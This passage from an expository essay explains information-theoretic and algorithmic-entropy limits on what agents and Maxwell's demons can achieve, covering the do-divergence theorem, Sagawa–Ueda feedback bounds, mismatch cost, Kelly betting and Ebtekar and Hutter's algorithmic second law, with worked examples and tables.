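A fifty-bit password has such a large effect only because someone has already built a lock that responds to it. The agent also has to know how the lock works, and the mutual information between its actions and the password doesn't include this knowledge.

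A full description of the lock can be much longer than the password. Suppose the lock swaps the message into the register one bit at a time. A list of its operations would have to identify the two bits in each swap. In a world of over a million bits, it takes about 20 bits to identify each one, so the list would be longer than the message. A regular lock has a much shorter description, such as "swap every bit of the message with the corresponding bit of the register". Natural laws are regular in this way, so a chemist who knows which catalyst produces ammonia can use that short piece of knowledge in any number of factories.

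Mutual information between actions and states generally does not measure what an agent knows about the laws of its environment. Years of research may go into choosing which lever a blind policy pulls. If the policy pulls the same lever every time, its actions have zero mutual information with the state, and its success counts towards the baseline.

Reversible laws also determine where the register's entropy goes. A reversible lock can swap the register's old contents with the agent's message, but it can't erase them. Like Maxwell's demon, the agent uses up blank memory. To fill the register with zeros, it must supply a million zeros of its own, and it ends up holding the register's million random bits.

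### The do-divergence theorem

Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell later proved a theorem with a different baseline. It compares an agent with a blind copy that takes each action as often as the agent does but ignores its observations. For example, if a demon opens a door in a gas container 30 per cent of the time, its blind copy does too, but without regard to where the molecules are.

The comparison uses *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q:

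D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log₂ (P(y)/Q(y))

It is the average number of extra bits we would need to record outcomes drawn from P if we used a code designed for Q. It is zero only when the distributions are the same. If O is what the agent observes, A its action and Y the outcome, the theorem is

D(P(Y) ‖ P_blind(Y)) ≤ I(A;O)

The name comes from the notation do(A), which causality researchers use to mean that the variable A is set from outside rather than by its usual causes.

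To prove the theorem, write out the probability of each combination of observation, action and outcome for the agent and for its blind copy:

P(o,a,y) = P(o) P(a|o) P(y|a,o)

P_blind(o,a,y) = P(o) P(a) P(y|a,o)

The ratio of the first to the second is P(a|o)/P(a), since everything else cancels. The average of its logarithm is the divergence between the two full distributions, which equals the mutual information I(A;O). Looking only at the outcomes can't make the distributions easier to tell apart, so the divergence between the outcome distributions is at most I(A;O).

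Suppose the demon sorts n molecules into the right half of a container. Under the blind copy, each molecule is equally likely to end up in either half, so the chance of finding them all on the right is 1 in 2ⁿ. The divergence is n bits, and the demon's actions must share at least n bits of information with its observations. The demon can gather this information gradually by watching a small area around the door, without seeing all the molecules at once.

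The proof doesn't assume the second law of thermodynamics, so it avoids the circularity that Earman and Norton found in arguments about the demon. But it doesn't show how much work the demon must do, or how much entropy it must produce, to get its information.

### Comparing the two baselines

The do-divergence theorem limits what an agent can guarantee. If an agent with I bits of information always achieves some result, its blind copy must achieve that result with a probability of at least 2⁻ᴵ. With 10 bits, an agent can guarantee a result only if its blind copy would achieve it at least once in 1,024 attempts on average.

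This explains the lock example, because an agent that guesses the password at random clears the register once in 2⁵⁰ attempts, so the divergence is 50 bits, exactly the information in the password. Clearing the register removes a million bits of entropy, but a lucky guess would remove just as many. Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation, described earlier, also depends on how rarely an outcome at least as good would occur by default.

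A person dressing for the weather is another case where Touchette and Lloyd's baseline is too generous. It rains half the time, and the person can go out with or without an umbrella or stay at home. We record only whether they went out suitably equipped. If they always stay at home, the answer is always "no", which removes the full bit of uncertainty without any information about the weather. The baseline is therefore 1 bit, and the theorem can't show that someone who goes out every day and is right 99 per cent of the time knows anything about the weather. If this person takes the umbrella half the time, their blind copy is right only half the time. The divergence then shows that the person has at least 0.92 bits of information.

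The table gives the minimum information that each theorem implies in these cases.

| Case | Touchette–Lloyd | Do-divergence | Actual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing game, four digits seen | 1.17 | 1.64 | 4 |
| Guessing game, five digits seen | 4 | 4.02 | 5 |
| Password guarding a million random bits | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Dressing correctly 99 per cent of the time | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The do-divergence theorem does better in all four cases, but to calculate its baseline we have to know how often the agent takes each action and what each action would do in every state. Touchette and Lloyd's baseline depends only on the environment, so we can calculate it once and apply it to any agent.

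A large divergence also doesn't mean that the agent did well. A demon that used its observations to keep the gas evenly divided between the two halves would differ from its blind copy too, and so would a person who always dressed for the wrong weather. Conversely, an agent that always takes the same action is identical to its blind copy, so its divergence is zero even if that action puts the whole system in order.

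### When the world includes the agent

Both theorems treat the agent's action as separate from the state it acts on. For an embedded agent, it may seem natural to replace that state with the state of the whole world, W. But the whole world includes the agent and its action, so anyone who knew W would know A as well. The mutual information is then

I(W;A) = H(A) − H(A|W) = H(A)

This is the entropy of the agent's own choices. Suppose the valve robot's sensor is unplugged, and it tosses a coin to decide whether to turn the valve. The world contains the result of the toss, so the robot's action shares 1 bit of information with the world. The robot with a working sensor also turns the valve half the time, so it gets the same score, and the measure no longer distinguishes it from the robot that guesses.

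Wentworth ran into this problem when he considered whether a limit might hold for the whole world even though a lock can break it for one part. Touchette and Lloyd's limit on entropy reduction is also uninformative when applied to the whole world. Under reversible laws, the world's exact entropy never changes, so the reduction is always zero and the limit holds for every agent, whatever it knows.

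The limit therefore has to refer to information about the rest of the world, or about some part of it such as the valve. The robot with the unplugged sensor then has zero bits of information about the valve, and the robot with the working sensor has 0.53 bits.

It isn't always obvious what to leave out of the environment. Suppose the robot writes its sensor reading in a notebook and checks the notebook before acting. If we count the notebook as part of the environment, the robot's action shares a full bit with the environment, because the notebook determines what the robot does. If we count it as part of the robot's memory, the action shares only 0.53 bits with the rest of the environment. To find out how much the robot has learned about the valve, we have to treat the notebook as memory, even though it lies outside the robot's body.

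## What an inaccurate belief costs

The robot with the mixed-up labels, described earlier, has 0.53 bits of information about its valve but is still wrong nine times in ten. Mutual information limits how well an agent can do, and the probabilities the agent acts on determine how close it comes to that limit. In a one-molecule engine, an agent that falls short of the limit extracts less work than it could have.

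### A limit on work

A system's *free energy* F is its energy minus its temperature times its entropy. If the surroundings are all at temperature T, an agent that makes no measurements can extract at most as much work as the system loses in free energy. Sagawa and Ueda (2007), in *Second Law of Thermodynamics with Discrete Quantum Feedback Control*, extended this limit to an agent that measures the system and chooses its next step according to the result:

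W ≤ −ΔF + kT ln 2 × I

Here W is the average work extracted, ΔF is the change in free energy, and I is the mutual information in bits between the system and the measurement result. In Szilard's engine the gas ends in the state it started in, so ΔF is zero and one bit allows kT ln 2 of work.

The proof resembles Touchette and Lloyd's. Knowing the measurement result lowers the entropy of the system and its surroundings by I bits on average. The agent's response is reversible, so it can't lower that entropy further. The agent reaches the limit only if its response leaves the same final state after every result. If the final state still depends on the result, the agent hasn't used all its information.

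The limit covers only the engine, not the work of measuring and of resetting the memory. That work keeps the complete cycle within the second law. *Fundamental limits for thermodynamic control with quantum feedback* (2025) extends the limit to quantum memories and finds that any advantage from quantum feedback must also be offset elsewhere in the cycle.

### An engine with an unreliable record

Suppose the engine's record of the molecule's side is right 90 per cent of the time. The demon can no longer push the partition all the way across the box, because doing so would squeeze the molecule into no space whenever the record was wrong. Sagawa and Ueda (2011), in *Information Thermodynamics*, analysed an engine in which the demon slowly slides the partition partway, until the recorded side takes up a fraction q of the box, and then removes it. We can treat q as the demon's credence that the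 record is right.

If the record is right, the molecule expands from half the box to a fraction q of it. If the record is wrong, the demon compresses the molecule from half the box to a fraction 1 − q. In units of kT ln 2, the average work is

0.9 log₂(2q) + 0.1 log₂(2(1 − q))

| Credence q | Work if the record is right | Work if it is wrong | Average work | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.531 |
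| 0.7 | 0.485 | −0.737 | 0.363 | 0.168 |
| 0.9 | 0.848 | −2.322 | 0.531 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.986 | −5.644 | 0.323 | 0.208 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | −8.966 | 0.002 | 0.529 |
| 0.9999 | 1.000 | −12.288 | −0.329 | 0.860 |

The mutual information is 0.531 bits in every row, because the demon's credence doesn't affect how well the record matches the molecule. Only a demon with the correct credence turns all of this information into work. *Detailed Fluctuation Relation for Arbitrary Measurement and Feedback Schemes* (2018) notes the same gap in Sagawa and Ueda's limit, which doesn't depend on where the partition ends up and so holds even for a procedure that extracts no work.

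A demon with a credence of 0.5 leaves the partition in the middle and gets no work from its record. At 0.999 it barely breaks even on average, and at 0.9999 it would do better to ignore the record. If the demon raises its credence from 0.9 to 0.9999, it gains only 0.15 more units of work when the record is right but loses 10 more when the record is wrong. With a credence of 1, a single wrong record would require infinite work.

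The shortfall is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, introduced in the previous section, of the true distribution from the believed one:

D = 0.9 log₂(0.9/q) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/(1 − q))

The demon wastes this work when it removes the partition. If its credence is 0.9, the molecule is in the larger part 90 per cent of the time, and that part is 90 per cent of the box. A freely moving molecule would divide its time in the same way, so removing the partition changes nothing. If its credence is 0.99, the molecule is in the smaller part 10 per cent of the time, although that part is only 1 per cent of the box. When the demon removes the partition, the molecule spreads out without pushing against anything, and the work of compressing it is lost. *Partially Observable Szilard Engines* (2021) gives the rule of thumb that the demon should leave the molecule a share of the box equal to the probability of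 error.

### The same formula in gambling

In 1956, John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, studied a gambler who receives unreliable tips. Suppose each bet has two equally likely outcomes, a winning stake pays back double, and the tips are right 90 per cent of the time. The gambler puts a fraction q of their money on the outcome in the tip and the rest on the other one. This multiplies their wealth by 2q if the tip is right and by 2(1 − q) if it is wrong, so the engine's formula gives the average number of doublings per bet.

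The gambler does best in the long run by betting 90 per cent on the tip. After 100 bets, their wealth has typically grown by a factor of about 10¹⁶. A gambler who puts 99.99 per cent on each tip typically ends up with about an eight-billionth of what they started with.

The comparison is imperfect because the logarithm has a different source in each case. It matters to Kelly's gambler because winnings multiply from one bet to the next. Someone who makes a single bet and wants the highest average payout should stake everything on the tip, since that multiplies their money by 1.8 on average. The demon's work adds up from one cycle to the next, and the logarithm comes from the gas law, because the work of expansion depends on the ratio of the volumes. Overconfidence therefore lowers the demon's average work even in a single cycle.

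### Expectations built into a machine

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2016), in *Dependence of dissipation on the initial distribution over states*, found a similar cost in any fixed process that runs in surroundings at a constant temperature. A process *dissipates* work when it uses work that nobody could recover afterwards, even with ideal equipment. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call the starting distribution that leads to the least dissipation the process's *prior*, q₀. If the actual starting distribution is r₀, and the process turns q₀ into q₁ and r₀ into r₁, then

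extra dissipated work = kT ln 2 × [D(r₀‖q₀) − D(r₁‖q₁)]

Later papers call this the *mismatch cost*. Kolchinsky and Wolpert derive it from the fact that dissipation is lowest at q₀, so a tiny shift from q₀ towards r₀ doesn't change the dissipation to first order. The heat a process releases is a plain average over its starting states and cancels out of the comparison. Only entropy terms remain, and they combine into the two divergences. The result doesn't depend on what happens between the start and the end. It is exact if the prior gives every state some probability, and otherwise the right-hand side is a lower bound.

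The reset described earlier, designed for a memory that holds 0 with a probability of 90 per cent, takes 0.47 units of work on such a memory. If the memory is equally likely to hold 0 or 1, the divergence is 0.74 bits at the start and zero at the end, since every reset memory is the same. The reset then takes 1.74 units, while one designed for an even chance would take 1. Flipping a bit has no mismatch cost, because the assumed and actual distributions differ as much afterwards as they did before.

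An agent can also waste energy by not knowing that two things are connected. As described earlier, it can clear a duplicate memory cell without dissipating energy, but only if it knows that the cell is a duplicate. If its equipment treats the copy and the original as unrelated, it clears the copy with an ordinary reset and wastes kT ln 2 of energy.

*Nonequilibrium thermodynamics of uncertain stochastic processes* (2022) considers a computer whose users each supply a different distribution of inputs, so no single prior fits them all. For an operation like a reset, which always produces the same final distribution, the best prior is the average of the users' distributions. If one user's bits are 0 nine times in ten and another's are 1 nine times in ten, the best prior for a randomly chosen user gives 0 and 1 equal probability. A reset designed for that prior still wastes 0.53 units per bit,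 which is also the amount of information the user's identity gives about the bit.

A prior in this sense is a physical property of a machine. An experimenter could in principle find it by running the machine from different starting distributions and measuring the dissipation, so it depends less on an observer's choices than the interpretation maps discussed earlier. A machine that only rearranges its states, like the bit flip, has no unique prior, because it dissipates the same amount from every starting distribution. The mismatch cost covers only the dissipation above the machine's own minimum. A badly built machine may have a large minimum, and so waste a lot of energy even with a perfect prior.

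### The model that earns the most work

These formulas give averages over many runs. Boyd, Crutchfield and Gu (2020), in *Thermodynamic Machine Learning through Maximum Work Production*, worked out how much work an agent can extract from one particular sequence of symbols. The symbols are physical, such as a row of particles that each point up or down. The agent takes them one at a time, uses its memory to predict the next one, and turns each predictable symbol into a random one, much as a demon uses up blank tape. If the sequence has L symbols from an alphabet of n, the work is

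W = kT ln 2 × [L log₂ n + log₂ P(sequence)]

where P(sequence) is the probability that the agent's model gives to the whole sequence.

Suppose the sequence has 100 binary symbols, 90 of which are 1s, and the agent's model treats each symbol as an independent draw with a probability q of being 1. The work the agent extracts is then exactly 100 times the average in the engine table. It is greatest at q = 0.9, which also makes the observed sequence most probable. Statisticians call this the *maximum-likelihood* model, and many machine-learning methods look for it. Boyd and colleagues prove that, among the agents they consider, the one that extracts the most work is always the one whose model makes the data most probable.

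Memory lets an agent use patterns that no single symbol shows. In a sequence that alternates between 0 and 1, each symbol looks random on its own, so an agent without memory extracts no work. An agent with memory that expects alternation but doesn't know which symbol comes first gives each of the two possible sequences a probability of 1/2. From 100 symbols it extracts 99 units of work, one for every symbol after the first. But if the sequence ever breaks the pattern, the agent's loss is infinite, like that of the demon with a credence of 1, because it gave the break a probability of 0.

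The equivalence between maximizing work and maximizing likelihood holds only for agents that waste nothing when their own model is true and remember everything about the past that is relevant to the future under that model. Choosing agents by the work they extract can also lead to overfitting, a well-known weakness of maximum likelihood. The agent that extracts the most work from a given 100 symbols is one that was certain of exactly those symbols in advance, and it may fail completely on the next 100. Boyd and colleagues leave how well the selected agents do on later data to future research.

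### Memory that predicts nothing

An agent can also waste work by keeping accurate information that has no bearing on the future. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, studied a system driven by a changing signal. At each step, the system's state shares some information with the present value of the signal, which they call its memory, and some with the next value, which they call its predictive power. They found that when the signal changes, the average dissipated work is

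kT ln 2 × (I_memory − I_predictive)

The difference in brackets is called *nostalgia*. An agent could turn its correlation with the signal into work, but it loses the chance to do so with the part that doesn't survive the change.

Suppose a memory cell always matches a valve's present position, and the valve has a 10 per cent chance of switching before the next step. The cell has 1 bit of memory and 0.53 bits of predictive power, so each step dissipates 0.47 units of work. If the valve never moved, the cell would waste nothing. If a coin toss set the valve at every step, the cell's whole bit would be useless one step later.

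The system may waste more work as it settles after each change, so the total nostalgia over a whole run is only a lower bound on the dissipation. *Energy dissipation and information flow in coupled Markovian systems* (2018) calculated both quantities for some simple models. The bound was tight when the system settled quickly and the signal strongly affected its energy, and nostalgia made up the smallest share of the dissipation when the signal's effect was weak. Garner (2019), in *The fundamental thermodynamic bounds on finite models*, derived a similar result for devices that generate patterns. These devices waste work when they store and then discard information about a pattern's past that never affects its future.

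A system can have low nostalgia, meaning little useless memory, without predicting well. A stone that doesn't respond to the signal has no useless memory because it has no memory. Only a system that has to keep track of its surroundings for some other reason can save work by being selective about what it stores.

### When actions change what the agent sees

In all these cases, the agent's actions have no effect on what it observes next. Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *The Work Capacity of Channels with Memory*, removed this restriction. In their model, an agent and its environment take turns. The agent sends out a symbol, its action, and the environment returns another, the percept. Both can have a finite memory. The agent gains work by turning predictable percepts into unpredictable actions, and its long-run average work per round, in units of kT ln 2, is

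H(action | memory) − H(percept | memory)

Each term is the entropy that remains once we know the state of the agent's memory just before the percept arrives. The environment's *work capacity* is the highest average any agent can achieve.

If actions don't affect percepts, an agent reaches this capacity exactly when it remembers everything that helps predict the next percept, chooses its actions completely at random, and forgets those actions. Fiderer and colleagues prove this for environments whose hidden state an observer can track from the symbols going in and out.

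Both rules can fail if actions affect percepts. In one example, the environment returns a 0 when the agent outputs a 0, and a random bit when the agent outputs a 1. The table compares four strategies.

| Strategy | Entropy of action | Entropy of percept | Work per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always send 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Send 0 or 1 with equal probability, and remember which | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Send 0 or 1 with equal probability, and forget which | 1 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
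| Send 0 with a probability of 71 per cent, and forget which | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.27 |

The last strategy reaches the work capacity. To predict its percepts as well as possible, the agent would have to know which symbol it had just sent. But it could have extracted work by randomizing a symbol it knows, and it gives up that work when it sends the known symbol instead. In this environment, an agent that predicts as well as possible can never extract more than zero work. An agent that acts completely at random extracts more, but it falls short of the capacity because it receives too many random bits in its percepts.

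Fiderer and colleagues prove that such environments exist, but they don't prove that prediction is wasteful whenever actions have consequences. Their agents are also idealized. Each has a fixed program already suited to its environment, works at a constant temperature, and carries out every step at the limit set by the second law. Work is their only goal, so an agent that needed accurate predictions for something else might have good reason to spend work on them. The environment must also do work to make its symbols predictable, and Fiderer and colleagues leave open whether an agent can always recover all of that work when the environment has a memory.

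## Entropy of a single state: the algorithmic theorems

A single physical state has no Shannon entropy until someone supplies a probability distribution for it. For a gas that has settled to a steady temperature and pressure, physicists agree on the distribution. Far from equilibrium there may be no obvious choice, especially if the state results from a long computation.

Suppose one computer memory holds the first trillion binary digits of π and another holds the results of a trillion coin tosses. Each has a Shannon entropy of zero for someone who knows the contents of both, and a trillion bits for someone who knows neither and considers every string equally likely. Neither distribution distinguishes the two memories, but Bennett argued in 1982 that only a memory with simple contents, such as the digits of π, can do useful work.

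*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) explains why. An observer who reads a small number of the digits can find a short program that prints them, and can then predict the rest of the memory. Predictable memory can be used like blank memory, and a trillion blank cells can yield about 3 × 10⁻⁹ joules of work at room temperature. With the coin tosses, the observer has to read every bit, and clearing the memory then leaves a copy of its contents somewhere else.

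### Entropy without a distribution

Bennett proposed defining the entropy of a state x as its Kolmogorov complexity K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x. This definition fits the intuition that a broken glass is more disordered than a whole one, regardless of what anyone knows about them.

Zurek (1989), in *Algorithmic randomness and physical entropy*, combined this measure with Shannon's. He wanted to know how much work an engine could get from a gas if its operator could measure the gas and then compute what to do. If d is the operator's record of the measurements, Zurek's *physical entropy* is

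S = K(d) + H(state | d)

The first term is the length of the shortest program that outputs the record. The second is the Shannon entropy that remains once we know the record. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010), by Baez and Stay, quotes a similar sum multiplied by k ln 2, which converts it from bits to physical units.

A gas made up of a million of Szilard's one-molecule boxes, numbered and with their partitions in place, shows how the sum works. A demon measures the boxes one by one. The molecules' sides follow no pattern in one version of the gas and alternate between left and right in the other. For the alternating version, we assume that a 100-bit program is enough to describe the record at each stage. The table's figures are in bits.

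| Boxes measured | Missing information | Shortest record, no pattern | Physical entropy | Shortest record, alternating | Physical entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 500,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 100 |

Once the demon has measured every box, it can extract a million units of work (each kT ln 2) from either gas. It then has to reset its memory. If the molecules have no pattern, the reset takes a million units and the demon gains nothing. If the molecules alternate, the demon can first compress its record to 100 bits, so the reset takes only 100 units and the demon keeps 999,900. The second law still holds, because the alternating gas started in an unusually orderly state and ended in a disorderly one.

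Zurek describes a way to compress the record without doing any work. The demon runs the short program to make a second copy of the record, uses that copy to blank out the original, and then runs the program backwards to remove the second copy. The demon can do this only if it already has the short program.

Zurek's sum depends on what the observer has chosen to measure. In 1994 Péter Gács removed this dependence by fixing a coarse-graining in advance and letting x be the cell that contains the exact state. The uncertainty that remains is then just the logarithm of the cell's volume:

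S(x) = K(x) + log₂ π(x)

This is the *algorithmic entropy* that Ebtekar and Hutter use in their 2025 *Physical Review E* paper. Here π(x) is the volume of cell x in the space of exact states, not the number π.

For a gas, a cell might contain all the exact states that share a temperature, pressure and chemical composition. Ebtekar and Hutter estimate that specifying a hundred such quantities to a dozen digits each takes only a few kilobits. Nearly all the entropy then comes from the cell's volume, and the formula reduces to Boltzmann's definition of entropy. A computer memory needs finer cells, since two memories at the same temperature can hold different data for years. If each setting of the memory is a separate cell and all the cells have the same volume, their entropies differ only in K.

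### When the definitions agree

Zurek proved that, for any distribution over states, the average complexity lies between two limits:

H ≤ average K ≤ H + K(distribution) + constant

The lower limit holds because the shortest programs for the states form a code, and no code has an average length below the Shannon entropy. For the upper limit, we can write a program that computes the distribution, works out an efficient code from it, and decodes one codeword. If we supply the distribution as input, the program doesn't have to describe it, so the average complexity given the distribution equals the Shannon entropy up to a constant.

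The litre of helium described earlier has enormous entropy, but its equilibrium distribution has a very short description. Nearly every state the gas enters also has about the average complexity, so the choice of definition makes practically no difference.

In other cases the definitions disagree. Ebtekar and Hutter describe a robot that flips a hidden coin to decide whether to drain its battery. Afterward, the robot can do either a full charge's worth of work or none, and the algorithmic entropy of the actual state reflects which. A calculation from the Shannon entropy averages over the two cases and gives about half a charge's worth.

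A poor choice of distribution can also hide usable work. If an engineer treats the digits of π as random, the calculated entropy is far too high, and a machine that compresses the digits will seem to violate the second law.

The opposite error comes from a distribution that gives one complicated state a probability of 1. The distribution's Shannon entropy is zero, which implies that someone who knows the state could clear it without raising entropy elsewhere. Ebtekar and Hutter reply that to use this knowledge, someone must physically encode it in a memory device such as a brain. The encoded copy is as complex as the state, and the algorithmic definition includes it in the physical system.

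### A second law for single states

In 1984 Leonid Levin proved a law called *randomness conservation*, on which Ebtekar and Hutter base their second law. If x is a system's cell now and y is its cell later, then

average of 2^(S(x) − S(y)) ≤ c

The average is over the random changes that can happen in between, and c is a constant. Large falls in entropy must be extremely improbable, because otherwise the left side would be enormous. Apart from a small constant, the chance that entropy falls by more than n bits is less than 2⁻ⁿ. A fall of 1,000 bits is therefore almost impossible, even though it is only about 10⁻²⁰ joules per kelvin.

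The argument is simplest when all cells have the same volume, so that entropy is just K. The exact laws of motion preserve volume, so the probabilities of all the transitions into a cell add up to 1, as do the probabilities of the transitions out of it. Suppose cell x leads to cell y with probability 1/8. At most eight cells can lead to y with a probability of 1/8 or more, so someone who knows y and the law needs only about 3 more bits to identify x. In general, if the transition from x to y has probability P, the number of extra bits is about log₂(1/P). A description of y plus these bits is a description of x, so x can be more complex than y by at most about log₂(1/P) bits.

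This alone would allow entropy to fall steadily through a series of unlikely transitions. The full inequality is, up to small corrections,

K(x) − K(y) ≤ log₂(1/P) − K(y | x)

where K(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs y when given x. Suppose the law spreads x evenly over 1,024 cells, so log₂(1/P) is 10. Picking out one of these cells usually takes about 10 bits as well, which leaves no room for a fall. For the complexity to fall by n bits, y must be one of the few cells that take only 10 − n bits to pick out, and fewer than one cell in 2ⁿ meets this condition.

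When cells differ in size, the theorem needs the volume term. Ebtekar and Hutter give an example in which a system alternates between one large "hub" cell and a randomly chosen small cell. With 1,024 small cells of volume 1, the hub has a volume of 1,024. The hub takes almost no bits to describe, but the base-2 logarithm of its volume is 10. A typical small cell takes about 10 bits to describe, and the logarithm of its volume is zero. K alternately rises and falls by about 10 bits, while the algorithmic entropy, which is K plus the logarithm of the volume, stays at about 10 bits.

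The theorem also needs a correction for elapsed time. A system that eventually returns to its orderly starting state has low entropy at that moment, but only because the moment takes many bits to specify. Entropy can therefore fall by up to the complexity of the elapsed time. Ebtekar and Hutter calculate that any duration up to the present age of the universe, measured in Planck times, takes fewer than 219 bits to specify, which is physically negligible.

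### Why the second law needs randomness

If the law of motion is deterministic, reversible and simple, the algorithmic entropy can hardly change. Anyone who has the starting state, the law and the elapsed time can compute the present state, so its complexity can't exceed the sum of their complexities. A computer could scramble a blank memory with a fixed reversible rule until the contents looked random, but a short program would still reproduce them.

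Zurek expected algorithmic entropy to rise even under deterministic laws, because describing a state reached after a very long time requires a long number to specify when it occurs. Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf proved in 2016 that a state's complexity doesn't fall if the starting state shares no algorithmic information with the dynamical law, and they interpreted this as the source of the second law. Ebtekar and Hutter point out that the rise can't exceed the complexity of the dynamical law. No deterministic law that people could write down is complex enough for the rise to matter physically.

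They conclude that substantial increases in entropy require randomness, which in classical physics comes from coarse-graining. A random law is equivalent to tossing coins at each step to choose a reversible rule. We then also need the results of the tosses to reconstruct the state, so the entropy can rise by as many bits as there are tosses.

### Heat and work

Ebtekar and Hutter apply the theorem to a system whose surroundings stay at a temperature T, and obtain an algorithmic version of Landauer's principle. The system must release at least about kT ln 2 of heat for each bit by which its complexity falls, apart from a constant and unlikely fluctuations.

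The minimum heat released by erasing a memory depends on what the memory holds, not on how many cells it has. For a million random bits, the minimum is about a million units. For a million digits of π, it is only one unit for each bit of the shortest program that prints them. An ordinary reset treats every cell as random, so it would release about a million units in either case. With the digits of π, almost all of that heat reflects newly produced entropy, which a reversible computer could avoid by running the calculation of π backwards.

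For work, Ebtekar and Hutter define a free energy that belongs to a single state:

F(x) = E(x) − kT ln 2 × K(x)

E is the energy of the system. If W is the work done on the system during a change, then

average of exp((ΔF − W)/kT) ≤ c

Jarzynski's equality, a result about small systems, has almost the same form, with an equals sign and a 1 on the right, but its free energies are defined for probability distributions. In the algorithmic version, the work and the free energy loss both refer to a single run, and a system is very unlikely to deliver much more work than it loses in free energy.

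### Maxwell's demon in a single run

In Ebtekar and Hutter's simplest model of Maxwell's demon, the demon starts with a blank memory and faces a system in a complicated state x. It copies x into its memory, then uses the copy to put the system into a standard state 0:

(0, x) → (x, x) → (x, 0)

Neither step takes two different starting states to the same final state, so both can happen under a deterministic, reversible law. For a string x of a million random bits, the algorithmic quantities are approximately as follows.

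| Stage | K(memory) | K(system) | Mutual information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| State copied | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| System cleared | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

The figures change in the same way as the joint entropy and mutual information of the valve and its matching memory cell, but they describe a single run with a particular x and don't require a probability for x. As in Szilard's engine, the demon can't blank its memory at the end, because a rule that did this for every x would merge different states. A rule made specially for this x could avoid merging states, but it wouldn't be simple, because it would have to contain a million bits of information about x.

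Most demons measure only part of a system. Let m be the record of such a measurement, and suppose the demon uses m to change the system from x to y while leaving m as it is. By the second law, the pair (m, y) is at least as complex as the pair (m, x), apart from small corrections and unlikely fluctuations. Subtracting K(m) from both sides gives

K(x) − I(m:x) ≤ K(y) − I(m:y)

where I is the algorithmic mutual information defined earlier. Since I(m:y) can't be appreciably below zero,

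K(x) − K(y) ≤ I(m:x)

The demon can reduce the system's entropy by at most the amount of information it has about the system. A demon that records the first 300,000 of the million bits can set those bits to zero, reducing the system's complexity to 700,000 bits.

This resembles Touchette and Lloyd's theorem with a baseline of zero. The baseline is zero because the inequality assumes that no heat leaves the system and that the record stays the same while the demon acts. The password lock described earlier violates the second assumption, because the agent swaps its own blank memory for the register's contents. Daniel C's *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* applies these results to agents and their beliefs.

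### What happens to a correlation nobody uses

Ebtekar and Hutter also ask when measurement itself produces entropy. Rearranging the definition of algorithmic mutual information gives the total entropy of a memory x and an object y:

K(x,y) = K(x) + K(y) − I(x:y)

While the two systems are separate, neither can lose appreciable entropy. Levin also proved that separate systems can't gain appreciable algorithmic mutual information, so no term can appreciably lower the total.

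Suppose a memory holds an exact copy of an object's million random bits, and the surroundings then scramble the object. The object was already random, so its complexity and the memory's both stay at a million bits. But their mutual information falls from a million bits to zero, so their joint complexity rises from one million bits to two million. This entropy was produced when scrambling made the two records differ, and none was produced by copying the object.

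The demon could have avoided this loss by undoing its measurement, as described earlier, while the two still matched. A demon might therefore try to cheat by undoing every unfavorable measurement. For example, it could check a gas of ten molecules, extract work if they are all in the left half, and otherwise undo the measurement and try again later. Zurek called such a demon the "demon of choice".

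Zurek (1998), in *Algorithmic randomness, physical entropy, measurements, and the Demon of Choice*, found that resetting the demon's record takes, on average, at least as much work as the demon gains from these fluctuations. In the example, all ten molecules are on the left once in 1,024 attempts, and the demon then gets 10 units of work, an average of 0.0098 per attempt. To know whether to extract work or undo the measurement, it must at least record whether the attempt succeeded. That record has a Shannon entropy of 0.0112 bits, so resetting it takes 0.0112 units of work on average, slightly more than the demon gains.

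Over a long period, a memory of limited size can't keep gaining or losing entropy, so the heat it takes in when it becomes random must roughly balance the heat it gives off when it is cleared. Any net heat comes from entropy the machine produced. In principle, a computer can therefore generate random numbers, calculate and take measurements without giving off any net heat, provided it never discards a correlation or a known pattern without using it.

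### Compressible strings as food

Ebtekar and Hutter illustrate the value of low entropy with an imaginary organism that lives on compressible data. Its memory has room for 20 characters of 6 bits each. At the start, five characters hold waste from the previous cycle and the other 15 are blank.

The organism swaps 12 of its 15 blanks for 12 characters of junk from its environment, then copies its genome into the space this clears in the environment. It has three blanks left. It then exchanges its 17 characters of waste for the string "YummyAlphabetSoup" and compresses that to five characters, which brings it back to 15 blanks. Every step is reversible. The environment ends up with a copy of the genome, and with waste in place of the compressible string.

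An organism that tries to compress an incompressible string uses up some of its blanks. If it does this too often, it runs out and starves.

### An entropy nobody can compute

Because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, the organism can't always tell in advance which strings are compressible. No program can establish that a particular string's complexity is above some large number, because a short program could then search for such a string and print it, which would make the string simple. *Irreversibility and randomness* (2025) notes that the limit extends to infinite sequences. Even when mathematicians can define a particular random sequence, the standard axioms of mathematics determine only finitely many of its digits.

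Ebtekar and Hutter argue that a measure of entropy can obey a second law only if no program can verify its high values. If a program could verify high values of a rival measure, K′, a short program could search for a state with a K′ of a million bits and write it into memory. The same program could then clear the memory by the method Zurek's demon uses to compress its record. Assuming that adding a short program makes little difference to K′, clearing the memory would lower K′ by a million bits with nothing to offset the fall, so K′ would not obey a second law.

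In practice, physicists can estimate K from a simple distribution, since most samples from it have a complexity close to log₂(1/probability). This brings back the probabilities the theory was meant to avoid, but only to estimate K.

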